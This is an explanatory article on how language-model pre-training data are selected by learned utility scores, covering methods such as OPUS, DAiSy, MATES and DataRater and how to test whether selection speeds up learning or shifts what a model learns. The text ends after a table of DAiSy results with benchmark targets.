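# Does selecting pre-training data by learned utility change what a language model learns, and how can it be tested?

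## Pre-training data selection and the question to be tested

Pre-training data selection means choosing the text a large language model learns from during pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training. Most of this text comes from the public web, which contains far more text than a model can usually be trained on, including many spam pages, menus and duplicates. Developers have long discarded some of it. Newer methods also give each document a utility score, which estimates how much training on that document will help the model. Developers then train more on high-scoring documents and less, or not at all, on the rest.

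Models trained on selected text often outperform models trained on an unselected sample, but it is harder to tell whether they learned different things or the same things sooner. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, which is a later and much shorter stage of training, distinguishes between selection that changes the final model and selection that changes only the path training takes to reach it.

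### How pre-training works

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a training corpus of 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a body of text, and its parameters are adjusted slightly to raise the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

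The measure of success is the loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural, and a lower loss is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that always gives it a probability of one in twenty has a loss of 3.0. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257, the size Kaplan and colleagues used, starts at a loss of 10.8.

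Some text is easier to predict than other text, so if two models were trained on different data, their training losses don't show which model is better. The models have to be compared on the same held-out text, meaning text that was in neither model's training data. Even then, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) warns that changing the validation text can reverse which training corpus looks better. It is therefore safer to compare loss profiles, which list a model's losses on several kinds of text without averaging them.

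Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a run takes, follows from a rule of thumb that Kaplan and colleagues derived. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again. That makes six in all:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

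where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model of 1 billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens therefore costs about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The larger model described by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, an unusually well-documented open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion parameters and read 5.5 trillion tokens in pre-training, which comes to about $10^{24}$, nearly nine thousand times more. The formula covers training only. Whatever a developer spends on scoring documents comes on top.

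Loss falls slowly as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05 when developers size the model well for the compute budget. Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by roughly 3.4 percent, or about 0.1 nats at a loss of 3 nats. The exact exponent depends on the data and the setup, but a gap of 0.1 nats, which looks tiny on a chart, can match the gain from doubling the compute.

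The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters. Developers vary it on a schedule, typically a short warm-up followed by a long decline. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. The decline, called learning-rate decay, lowers the loss sharply, which makes it hard to judge a model partway through training. Developers save copies of the parameters at intervals, called checkpoints, but a checkpoint from the middle of a run has a higher loss than a model trained for just as long whose learning rate has already come down.

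Developers also test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually report the percentage right. Small models do no better than chance on many benchmarks, especially those with mathematics, code or multiple-choice questions, which is one reason researchers rely on loss in small experiments. After pre-training, models go through shorter stages of training, including instruction tuning, in which they learn to answer requests, and reinforcement learning, in which they learn from rewards for good answers. Below, "later training" means all of these shorter stages.

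### Why developers choose among documents

The simplest reason to select data is that far more text is available than the model will be trained on. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes a widely used collection of web text that holds 240 trillion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model above is trained on 20 billion, less than one ten-thousandth of that. Its developer will leave out nearly all of the collection either way, and selection only determines which part is used. With a fixed number of training tokens, each token of boilerplate takes the place of one that might have taught the model something.

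Data selection is sometimes meant to keep a model from learning a subject at all. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes material from an unwanted domain, then estimates how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same deliberately poor loss on that domain. In most work on utility scores, getting worse at a subject would be a side effect that is easy to miss.

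Four broad ways of choosing are in use, and a single training run may combine several.

Most pipelines first apply hand-written rules to drop pages that are repetitive, too short, too long or from blocked addresses, and often pages in the wrong language. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, such rules removed 84.6 percent of 252.6 billion web documents before any subtler step. Rules take little compute and anyone can read them, but they check only a document's surface features.

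Quality classifiers replace the rules with a learned score. The developer picks a small set of trusted text and trains a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which is to score every document, rank them and keep the top fraction. The score measures how closely a document resembles the trusted text and takes no account of the model in training, so a well-written page on a subject the model already knows scores as high as one on a subject it has yet to learn.

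Weighting whole domains is a coarser method. The developer groups the text by source or topic and decides what share of training each group gets. This reduces billions of decisions to a few dozen, but every document in a group gets the same weight, so a clear physics lecture counts as much as a garbled one if both are grouped under "science".

Learned utility scores rate individual documents by their effect on the model. Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, estimate how much one training step on a document would lower the model's loss on some chosen text, called the target set. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, train a second model to rate documents, and adjust it until training on the documents it rates highly makes a language model learn faster. Neither approach treats quality as a property of the text alone. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large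 Language Models*, make the same point more generally, saying that a document is of high quality for a given run if training on it improves the target from the model's current state. The same page can therefore be valuable early in training but useless later, or valuable for one target but harmful for another.

Data selection always has a target, and utility scores at least make it explicit. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) observes that developers of supposedly general quality filters try a filter, check the benchmarks, and adjust, so the benchmarks become an implicit target.

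A developer can use the documents' scores to reweight or select them. Reweighting multiplies each document's contribution to the training gradient by a weight. The gradient determines the direction in which each parameter moves. Selection, or filtering, is the special case in which every weight is zero or one, so each document is either dropped or kept.

The pool is the full body of candidate text from which the training data are selected, and it has usually been cleaned already. For Olmo 3, the pool was 9.31 trillion tokens of cleaned text from web pages, scientific papers, code and other sources, and the final training mix was 5.93 trillion tokens. The random baseline is a model trained on documents drawn uniformly from the same pool as the selected ones. If the baseline's documents came from a different, dirtier pool, the effect of the cleaning rules would be mistaken for an effect of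 the utility score.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"Selection helps" can mean at least three things, and a study that supports one of them may say little about the others.

The first is speed-up: the selected model reaches the same loss profile as the random baseline with fewer tokens or less compute. Someone who finds a quicker road to work arrives at the same office, only earlier. For a language model this has a precise form. Write $L_i(C)$ for the loss on the $i$-th kind of text after compute $C$. Pure speed-up means that a single factor $s > 1$ fits every kind of text at once:

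$$L_i^{\text{selected}}(C) \approx L_i^{\text{random}}(s \times C) \quad \text{for all } i$$

With $s = 2$, the selected model after 50 billion tokens would look like the baseline after 100 billion on news, code, fiction and every other kind of text on the list. To support this claim, a researcher needs losses on several kinds of text at several points in both runs, and a full count of the compute used for scoring.

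The second is reallocation, in which the selected model gets better at some kinds of text or task and worse at others, relative to the random baseline. This shifts what the model learns rather than making it learn faster. Evidence for reallocation requires separate results for different kinds of text and task, including text unrelated to the target set, where losses are likely.

Selecting data may only speed up training, and this is a serious possibility. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that when models are pre-trained on the same data, those that reach the same loss on one kind of text tend to have similar losses on others, across different architectures and even at early checkpoints. Training on fixed data therefore mostly moves a model along one curve relating these losses. The same paper finds that changing the data shifts the curve, so a model trained on selected data could be moving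 along the baseline's curve faster, or it could have left that curve.

Results can also fall between these two cases. At equal compute, a model trained on selected data might beat the baseline on everything, but by as much as tripling the baseline's compute would improve it on science text, and only as much as 10% more compute would improve it on fiction. This is not reallocation in the strict sense, because nothing got worse, but no single factor $s$ describes the gains either.

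The third claim is that data selection makes a lasting difference, one that remains after more compute or later training. To test this, researchers can continue both training runs, or give both models the same later training, and then measure the difference again. If it has disappeared, selection only helped the model learn sooner.

This third claim is separate from the other two. A speed-up might hold at every budget, and reallocation might disappear once both models go through instruction tuning. More compute can even reverse the comparison, because a strict filter leaves less text, and a long enough run has to repeat that text while the baseline still sees new pages. Mohri and colleagues argue that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Most public evidence comes from models of up to a few billion parameters, and a difference at that size may not hold at a larger one.

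### Why a higher average does not settle it

The main result reported in this field is usually a higher average score across a set of benchmarks at equal compute. This result is compatible with all three claims, as the invented scores below (in percent correct) show.

| Run | Science questions | Everyday reasoning | Story endings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline, 100 billion tokens | 50 | 40 | 45 | 45 |
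| Random baseline, 200 billion tokens | 53 | 43 | 48 | 48 |
| Selected model A, 100 billion tokens | 53 | 43 | 48 | 48 |
| Selected model B, 100 billion tokens | 62 | 43 | 39 | 48 |

Both selected models beat the baseline by three points on average. On all three tasks, Model A scores what the baseline would score after twice as much training. Model B gains twelve points on science but loses six on story endings, and no amount of extra training on random text would be expected to produce the same changes in the baseline. A paper that reported only the average in the last column could truthfully claim a twofold compute saving for either model, but it would hide Model B's loss. Averages have hidden losses in real experiments too. In one Olmo 3 experiment on topic weights, the average over 54 tasks improved while 13 of them got worse.

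A better result at the end of training also doesn't show whether data selection changes what a model learns or only how fast it learns. Calian and colleagues describe their gains as better final performance and "not just" faster learning, but by "final" they mean the end of a fixed training budget. A model that only learns faster will also be ahead at that point, because it reached the baseline's final performance earlier and kept improving. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to train the baseline past that budget and compare a later checkpoint, task by task, with the model trained on selected data.

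The table doesn't show whether either advantage lasts. Model A's three points and model B's twelve could both disappear by a trillion tokens, or after a week of instruction tuning. The only way to find out is to train both models and the baseline further and repeat the measurements.

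## How a utility score is learned and turned into weights

Measuring exactly how much a document lowers the target loss (the model's loss on the target set) requires two complete training runs, one with the document and one without. Doing this for every document would take too much compute, so most methods estimate the effect of one or a few training steps and assume that documents that help over that short stretch are good to train on.

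### The value of one training step

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $L_V(\theta)$ for the target loss. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Write $g_V$ for the gradient of the target loss and $g_x$ for the gradient of the loss on document $x$. The simplest training rule, plain gradient descent, moves the parameters a short way against the document's gradient:

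$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_x$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small move, the target loss changes by roughly its gradient times the move:

$$L_V(\theta') \approx L_V(\theta) + \langle g_V, \theta' - \theta \rangle = L_V(\theta) - \eta \langle g_V, g_x \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The first-order utility of the document is the fall in target loss:

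$$U(x) = L_V(\theta) - L_V(\theta') \approx \eta \langle g_V, g_x \rangle$$

A document has a high utility if the parameter changes that make it easier to predict also make the target text easier to predict. Its utility is zero if those changes don't affect how well the model predicts the target text, and negative if they make the target text harder to predict. Utility also depends on the size of the document's gradient, so a document with a large gradient can outscore one whose gradient is smaller but better aligned with the target text's. Text that the model already predicts well usually has a small gradient, so a document's utility tends to shrink once the model has learned its content.

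The formula leaves out how gradients change during the step. It also covers only one step, so if a document helps the model learn something ten thousand steps later, the document's score doesn't include that benefit.

### Why the optimiser belongs in the score

Developers rarely train language models by plain gradient descent. They use an optimiser, a rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The common optimiser AdamW divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so a parameter whose gradients are usually tiny moves further than its raw gradient would suggest. A matrix $P$, called the preconditioner, describes this rescaling. The step becomes $\theta' = \theta - \eta P g_x$, and the same derivation gives

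$$U(x) \approx \eta \langle g_V, P g_x \rangle$$

Leaving $P$ out can change which document wins. Take a model with two parameters, whose gradients are typically about 5 and 0.1 in size, so that AdamW multiplies them by 0.2 and 10. Let the target gradient be (1, 0.2), and compare two documents:

| | Gradient | Raw inner product | With the preconditioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | (4, −0.1) | 3.98 | 0.6 |
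| Document B | (2, 0.2) | 2.04 | 0.8 |

Document A scores almost twice as high as document B when they are scored by raw gradients, but an AdamW step on B lowers the target loss more. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPUS* that earlier selection methods made this mistake because they scored documents as if the model were trained with plain gradient descent, when it was trained with a different optimizer.

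AdamW also uses momentum, a running average of past gradients, in each step. Wang and colleagues hold the optimiser's state fixed while they compare candidates. Past gradients then move the parameters by the same amount whichever document comes next, so the comparison depends only on the candidates' rescaled gradients. The same approach works for Muon, a newer optimiser that makes the update to each weight matrix about equally strong in every direction. Its preconditioner mixes the entries of the matrix's gradient instead of rescaling them one at a time. Holding the state fixed is an approximation for both optimisers, since a real step would also update the running estimates.

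### Computing the score during training

OPUS applies the formula directly at every training step. It reads a buffer of candidate sequences, scores them all, and trains the model on the ones it selects. The buffer held 32 sequences in the experiments with GPT-2 models of 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

The practical obstacle is size. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and storing a separate one for each candidate would take far too much memory. The way round this, known as the ghost technique, uses a fact about linear layers, the parts of the network that multiply an input vector $a$ by a matrix of parameters. For a single token, the gradient of that whole matrix is just the product of two short vectors: the input $a$ and the error signal $\delta$ at the layer's output. Both are available anyway during back-propagation, the backward pass through the network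 that computes gradients. If $V$ is the target gradient for the layer, the layer's contribution to the inner product is

$$\langle V, \delta a^\top \rangle = \delta^\top V a$$

This is a single number that can be computed without building the document's gradient matrix. Adding it up over tokens and layers gives the document's score. Wang and colleagues also compress the gradients. They reduce the largest gradient matrix in their 1.5-billion-parameter model from about 10 million entries to 8,192 numbers by adding entries together in random groups with random signs. On average, the inner product of two compressed gradients equals that of the originals.

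OPUS also saves compute in a cruder way, by scoring only the first 512 tokens of each sequence. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trains on sequences of 6,144 tokens, so the score covers only the first twelfth of each one.

Choosing the highest scorers one by one has a further problem. If two documents are near-copies, both have a high utility, but after training on one of them the other is worth much less. OPUS therefore fills its batch one document at a time and adjusts the scores as it goes. Let $G$ be the sum of the preconditioned gradients of the documents already in the batch. Training on those documents would shift the parameters by $-\eta G$, which would change the target gradient to about $g_V - \eta H G$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, records how each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. Putting the shifted gradient into the formula gives

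$$U(x) \approx \eta \langle P g_x, g_V \rangle - \eta^2 \langle P g_x, H G \rangle$$

The subtracted term penalizes redundancy. Since $H$ is far too large to compute, Wang and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which assumes that the loss curves equally in all directions. The penalty then measures how much a document's update overlaps with the updates from documents already chosen. This should discourage near-copies, but the size of the penalty is a rough guess because curvature in real networks varies greatly between directions.

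OPUS then samples documents with probabilities proportional to $e^{U(x)/\tau}$, where a lower temperature $\tau$ favours high-scoring documents more strongly. It uses random sampling because the target gradient at each step comes from only eight target documents, which makes the ranking noisy. Always taking the top-scoring documents would partly select for the quirks of those eight.

### Predicting the score for new documents

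OPUS has to run every candidate through the model, including the ones it rejects. DAiSy and MATES obtain utilities for fewer documents and train a predictor that needs little compute to rate the rest.

DAiSy gets the labels for its predictor from documents the model is already training on. Fan and Jaggi use the ghost technique to compute each document's utility during the normal backward pass. Because AdamW's preconditioner only rescales gradient entries, they can apply it once to the target gradient instead of to every document's gradient. They recompute the target gradient every 200 steps and reuse it in between.

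The predictor itself is about as simple as it could be. Each document has an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that a separate pre-trained model computes once from the text, so that similar texts have similar lists. Call it $\phi(x)$, with a 1 added at the end to allow for a constant. The predicted score is a weighted sum of its entries, $s(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$. Ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty on large coefficients, supplies the coefficients:

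$$w = (A + pI)^{-1} b, \qquad A = \sum \gamma^{k} \phi(x)\phi(x)^\top, \qquad b = \sum \gamma^{k} r(x)\phi(x)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the document's label, $p$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $k$ counts the labelled steps since the model trained on the document. With the default $\gamma = 0.999$, a label's influence falls to about 37 percent after 1,000 labelled steps. DAiSy collects labels at every fourth training step, so this decline takes roughly 4,000 training steps. $A$ and $b$ are running sums, so the program can refit $w$ every ten steps without going back to old documents.

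The labels are based on ranks rather than raw utilities. Fan and Jaggi found that the most extreme document could account for about 15 percent of the variance in a step, enough to distort a least-squares fit. They therefore rank the $n$ documents in each batch and replace rank $i$ with the matching point on a bell curve, $\Phi^{-1}((i - 0.5)/n)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the population into a position on the curve. Four documents would get the labels −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15, whatever their utilities were. This makes the fit stable but discards how much better the best document was than the rest.

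At each step, the program gathers candidates until it has between 2 and 64 times as much text as it needs, depending on the setting, and keeps the documents with the highest predicted scores. The predictor is linear, so it can't separate a sound document from a garbled one unless the embedding does. Once selection begins, at step 2,500, new labels come only from documents the predictor has picked, so it gets little evidence when it wrongly rejects some kind of text.

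MATES measures utility instead of approximating it. Yu, Das and Xiong, in *MATES*, start from classical influence functions, which estimate how a fully trained model would change if one document counted slightly more. That calculation needs the inverse of the Hessian, so they settle for a direct test. They take the current model, train it for one step on a single document, and record how far the target loss falls:

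$$U(x) = L_V(\theta) - L_V(\theta'_x)$$

where $\theta'_x$ are the parameters after that step. They then return to the original parameters and test the next document. This is a real optimiser step, so the preconditioner and the curvature are in the measurement without any approximation. The target was 1,024 examples from LAMBADA, a test in which a model must predict the last word of a passage. Late in the training of a 410-million-parameter model, 54 percent of the documents tested this way raised the target loss. That doesn't mean half the pool was harmful. A step on one document is much noisier than a step on a full batch, and some of the damage would cancel out among several hundred documents.

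The method runs in stages:

1. Train the model on random documents for 10,000 steps.
2. Measure the utility of 80,000 documents, one at a time.
3. Fine-tune BERT-base, a small pre-trained text model, to predict the measured utilities from the text.
4. Use it to score the whole pool, and sample 20 percent of the pool with a preference for high scores.
5. Train on that sample for 10,000 steps, measure 20,000 more documents, refit the predictor and select again.

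The refitting matters because the documents that help most change during training. The predictor is useful but far from exact. Yu and colleagues report a rank correlation between predicted and measured utilities of around 0.7 after 40,000 steps in one experiment, and between 0.35 and 0.50 across four different targets in another (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). At the lower end of that range, a large part of the final ranking reflects a small model's predictions from the text rather than the measured utilities.

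MATES also assumes that the effects of the documents in a batch add up, as does the first-order formula without a redundancy penalty. Yu and colleagues checked this by measuring the effects of 80,000 batches of 16 documents and using a regression to estimate each document's share. The regression ranked documents almost the same way as measuring them one at a time, with a correlation of 0.898. This is good evidence that effects roughly add up within a step, but it doesn't show whether they add up over thousands of steps, when documents can repeat or build on each other.

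### Learning ratings by training through the model

DataRater trains a rating network directly, without first computing utilities for it to predict. The network reads each document in a batch and outputs a number. The softmax function turns these numbers into weights that add up to one, and the language model takes a training step on the weighted documents. DataRater then measures the model's loss on held-out text. Back-propagation normally stops at the language model's parameters, but here it continues back through the training step and into the rating network. The resulting gradient, called a meta-gradient, gives the direction in which to change the ratings so that the held-out loss after the step would have been lower.

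This looks very different from the other methods, but the same inner product is inside it. Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization*, work through the chain rule for a similar system. With plain gradient descent, a weighted step gives $\theta' = \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i g_i$. The effect of a slightly larger weight on document $i$ is then

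$$\frac{\partial L_V(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\eta \langle g_V(\theta'), g_i \rangle = -U_i$$

so extra weight lowers the target loss at a rate equal to the document's first-order utility, with the target gradient taken after the step. Carrying the calculation on through the softmax to the rating $s_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L_V(\theta')}{\partial s_i} = -w_i \Big( U_i - \sum_j w_j U_j \Big)$$

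Training the rating network therefore raises the ratings of documents whose utility is above their batch's weighted average and lowers the rest. The network has to generalise from many such updates to documents it was not trained on.

The rating network must be trained to reduce loss on held-out text. If it were trained to reduce the weighted training loss, it could do so by giving all the weight to text the language model already predicts well, which would teach the model little.

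Calian and colleagues use a rating network with 50 million parameters and back-propagate through two training steps. They also tried one, four and eight steps, and found that using more than two made very little difference. This is some evidence that looking a short way ahead is enough, although even eight steps is very few compared with the 48,000 used to train their largest model. The training signal comes from eight language models with 400 million parameters each, which they restart periodically so that the ratings reflect both early and late stages of training. The finished network reads only the text, so a document's rating stays the same throughout a run.

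| Method | Source of the utility | What rates new documents | How often ratings change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | Formula, for every candidate | The language model itself | Every step |
| DAiSy | Formula, for documents in the training batch | Linear predictor on embeddings | Every 10 steps |
| MATES | Measurement after one real step | Fine-tuned BERT | Every 10,000 steps |
| DataRater | Meta-gradient through two steps | Rating network | Never, once trained |

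One variant of the DataRater idea, *BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tries to account for the effects of longer training. It trains the rating network together with a small proxy for the large model, and estimates how the proxy would end up after long training under different weights. This estimate again involves the inverse Hessian, but because the proxy is small, a few steps of gradient descent can approximate the Hessian's effect. A penalty keeps the proxy's predictions close to the large model's. Hao, Yu and colleagues train both the rating network and the proxy from scratch, because they think external pre-trained models make it hard to tell the benefit of selection from the benefit of what the external model already knew. This objection applies to BERT in MATES and to the embeddings in DAiSy.

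Sahi, Dohmann and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLRATER*, doubt that one number per document is enough. For models that handle both images and text, they train three rating networks, one each for visual understanding, reading text in images, and science. They use a biased version of the meta-gradient that takes less compute. An example stays in the training data if any of its three ratings is above a threshold, and the thresholds tighten during training. The three sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated, so a single rating would have had to trade these skills off against each other. The low correlation also means that when each network accepts its top 6.7 percent of examples, together they keep $1 - (1 - 0.067)^3$, or about 19 percent.

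### From scores to weights

The softmax turns scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into weights as follows:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If four documents have scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the exponentials of their scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 11.48, gives weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so four poor documents with scores −8, −9, −10 and −11 would get exactly the same weights, and the best of them would still supply most of the update.

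Uneven weights make the gradient noisier. A batch gradient is an average over a few documents that serves as an estimate of the average over the whole pool, and the estimate improves as more documents contribute. If each document's gradient has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has noise with variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$. With four equal weights, that is $0.25\sigma^2$. With the weights above, it is $0.48\sigma^2$, nearly twice as much. The effective sample size expresses this as a number of documents:

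$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 2.1$$

The developer has processed four documents but got a gradient about as noisy as an equal average of two. Spreading the scores further apart makes the gradient noisier. Doubling them to 4, 2, 0 and −2 cuts the effective sample size to 1.3, while halving them raises it to 3.1. The developer therefore has to trade off following the scores closely against averaging over enough text.

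The calculation assumes that all documents are equally noisy, but the low-scoring documents may well be noisier. Calian and colleagues consider corrupted copies of clean documents, whose gradients are right on average but more variable. They suggest weighting documents in inverse proportion to the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose two documents have noise variance 1 and two have variance 9. The average gradient has a noise variance of 1.25 with equal weights, and 0.56 with weights of 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. In this case uneven weights make the gradient less noisy, even though the effective sample size falls from 4 to 3.2. In a toy experiment with randomly corrupted text, the rating network learned to give lower weights to more heavily corrupted sequences.

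Softmax weights are convenient for training a rating network because back-propagation needs weights that can change smoothly. They are wasteful for training the final model, since a document with a weight of 0.03 takes as much compute to process as one with a weight of 0.64. Calian and colleagues therefore switch to top-K filtering, which scores a larger batch, keeps the highest-rated documents and gives them equal weight. This removes the loss of effective sample size. But the rating network learned under softmax weights, and its training did not test whether a sharp cut-off would work equally well.

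Keeping $N$ documents after discarding a share $\rho$ requires $N/(1-\rho)$ candidates. For a batch of 128 and a discard share of 75 percent, the program draws 512 candidates and drops 384. The DataRater paper gives the size of the larger batch as $N\rho/(1-\rho)$, but this is the number of documents to discard, 384 in this example. Drawing only 384 candidates would leave 96 documents instead of 128.

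The paper's formula for filtering documents one at a time also needs a correction. A document that outranks a share $p$ of the pool survives top-K filtering in a random batch of $B$ if at most $K-1$ of the other $B-1$ documents are better. The probability of that is

$$\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} \binom{B-1}{s} (1-p)^s p^{B-1-s}$$

The printed formula is missing the binomial coefficient, which counts the ways to choose the better documents. When the program keeps two documents out of four, it should keep a document in the middle of the ranking half the time, but the printed formula gives a quarter.

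Random sampling, as in OPUS and MATES, lies between soft weights and a sharp cut-off. It becomes top-K filtering at a temperature close to zero and a uniform draw at a very high temperature. Yu and colleagues compared three temperatures over the last 10,000 steps of a 410-million-parameter run. Average accuracy was 45.8 percent at a temperature of 1, 45.2 percent at 0 and 45.0 percent at 2. They interpret this as evidence that selection must balance quality and diversity. That may be right, but the gaps are about as large as the benchmarks' sampling error.

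### What reweighting does to the ideal answer

Weights can change how quickly a model learns to predict text, but they can also change which predictions are correct as far as training is concerned. Suppose that in the pool, token $y$ follows context $c$ with probability $p(y \mid c)$, and that training multiplies the loss on this case by a positive weight $w(c, y)$. A model with unlimited capacity and data, trained to the lowest possible weighted loss, would predict

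$$q^*(y \mid c) = \frac{p(y \mid c)\, w(c, y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid c)\, w(c, y')}$$

If the weight depends only on the context, it appears in every term and cancels. For example, tripling the weight of all chemistry contexts would not change the ideal predictions in chemistry or anywhere else. Any effect of such weights must come from limits on capacity, data or optimisation.

Real models have limited capacity, so weighting the data can change what they learn. For example, a model might be too small to tell two equally common contexts apart, where token X follows the first 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent of the time. It has to predict the same probability of X for both, and with equal weights the best prediction is 50 percent. If the first context has three times the weight of the second, the best prediction becomes 65 percent, which is more accurate for the first context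 and less accurate for the second. A larger model that could distinguish the contexts would predict 80 and 20 percent under either weighting. This reallocation is caused by limited capacity, so it should fade as models grow.

Weights that depend on the continuation are another matter. If X and Y follow a context equally often, and text with X has three times the weight of text with Y, the ideal probability of X is

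$$\frac{0.5 \times 3}{0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.75$$

Neither a larger model nor more training on the same weighted data will bring the probability of X back to 50 percent, because 75 percent is the correct probability for that data. If a filter instead removes every document that continues with Y, the ideal probability of X becomes 100 percent.

Utility scores apply to whole documents, so they usually do some of both. Every token in a document gets the document's weight, and what counts at a given point is the average weight of the documents that continue in each possible way:

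$$q^*(y \mid c) \propto p(y \mid c)\; \mathbb{E}[\,w(x) \mid c, y\,]$$

Suppose a score favours documents about chemistry and depends on nothing else. At the first word of a document, the subject is still open, so the ideal model gives chemistry a higher probability than its share of the pool. Half a page later, the subject is obvious and the next word gives no further information about the document's weight, so the ideal predictions match the pool's. If the score favours correct spelling instead, the correct and misspelled versions of a word lead to different average weights wherever a writer could make a mistake, so the ideal model gives misspellings a lower probability than their frequency in the pool throughout the document.

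The argument requires positive weights, but a filter sets many to zero. If no surviving document contains a certain context, the training objective does not constrain what the model predicts there, and the model has to generalise from other text. The argument also does not cover weights that change during training. OPUS, DAiSy and MATES change their scores as training proceeds, so the ideal predictions change too, and the final model depends on the order of the weights as well as their average.

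Whether weighting helps also depends on the target set. In DataRater's main experiments, the target set is held-out text from the same distribution as the pool, so the pool's own probabilities are the best predictions. With unlimited capacity and training, no weighting could beat a uniform one. Calian and colleagues still expect selection to help, because real training stops long before that limit and some documents add little to what the model has already learned. When the target set differs from the pool, the pool's probabilities are no longer the best predictions for it, and weights that favour some continuations over others can still help however long training lasts.

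## Choosing the target, and how it shapes the result

A utility score depends on a target set, which the developer has to choose before scoring any data. The target can be a sample of the pool, a small collection of text that the developer considers high quality, or questions from the benchmarks that will later be used to test the model. The same scoring method can produce very different models depending on this choice.

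Fan and Jaggi tested this by changing only DAiSy's target. They trained models with 124 million and 720 million parameters, each on 33.6 billion tokens drawn from FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned English web pages.

### A target that resembles the pool

In one group of runs with the 124-million-parameter model, the target was 976 held-out FineWeb documents spread evenly over 16 topics. The selected models ended 0.013 to 0.033 nats worse than the random baseline on general FineWeb text and about 0.03 to 0.05 nats worse on benchmark text. Benchmark accuracy was similar. The selector kept every topic close to its natural share of the pool. Fan and Jaggi treat these runs as a negative control, a test in which the method is not expected to help.

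The first-order formula suggests why there was so little to gain from selection. If the target text has the same distribution as the pool, the average gradient of a random batch equals the target gradient, apart from noise, so training on random batches already moves the model in the right direction. A selector can still find documents with a larger inner product, but this leaves out other documents that are just as typical of the target. In these runs, the small benefits predicted for single steps did not add up to a better model.

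This result also helps to explain DAiSy's other results. If its gains came simply from dropping junk pages, they should have appeared here too.

This result comes from only one model size and one random seed, and DataRater does report gains with a target that resembles its data pool. DataRater used a different method and pool, though, and a selector might have more to remove from a pool dirtier than FineWeb.

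### Benchmark questions as the target

In another group of runs, the target came from five benchmarks. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ contain science questions, PIQA contains questions about everyday physical tasks, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sentence that best continues a description. Fan and Jaggi used only the benchmarks' training questions, each followed by its correct answer, and kept the test questions out of both the target and the training data. In the table, "window" is the number of candidate tokens for each token kept, so with a window of 64 the selector kept about one token in 64.

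| Model | Window | Loss on benchmark text | Loss on general web text | ARC-Easy (%) | LAMBADA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | Random baseline | 3.521 | 2.887 | 47.0 | 33.8 |
| 124M | 4 | 3.299 | 3.001 | 53.5 | 35.9 |
| 124M | 16 | 3.160 | 3.163 | 59.1 | 34.6 |
| 124M | 64 | 3.040 | 3.278 | 62.9 | 30.7 |
| 720M | Random baseline | 3.255 | 2.590 | 55.4 | 42.9 |
| 720M | 4 | 3.040 | 2.708 | 62.9 | 46.6 |
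| 720M | 16 | 2.935 | 2.875 | 68.1 | 45.1 |
| 720M | 64 | 2.856 | 2.989 | 71.2 | 37.6 |

Stricter selection shifted performance substantially from general web text to benchmark text, raising the loss on the first and lowering it on the second every time. With a window of 64, the small model predicted benchmark text better than a model almost six times its size trained on randomly selected data. But the large model trained with the same window predicted general web text worse than the small model trained on randomly selected data.

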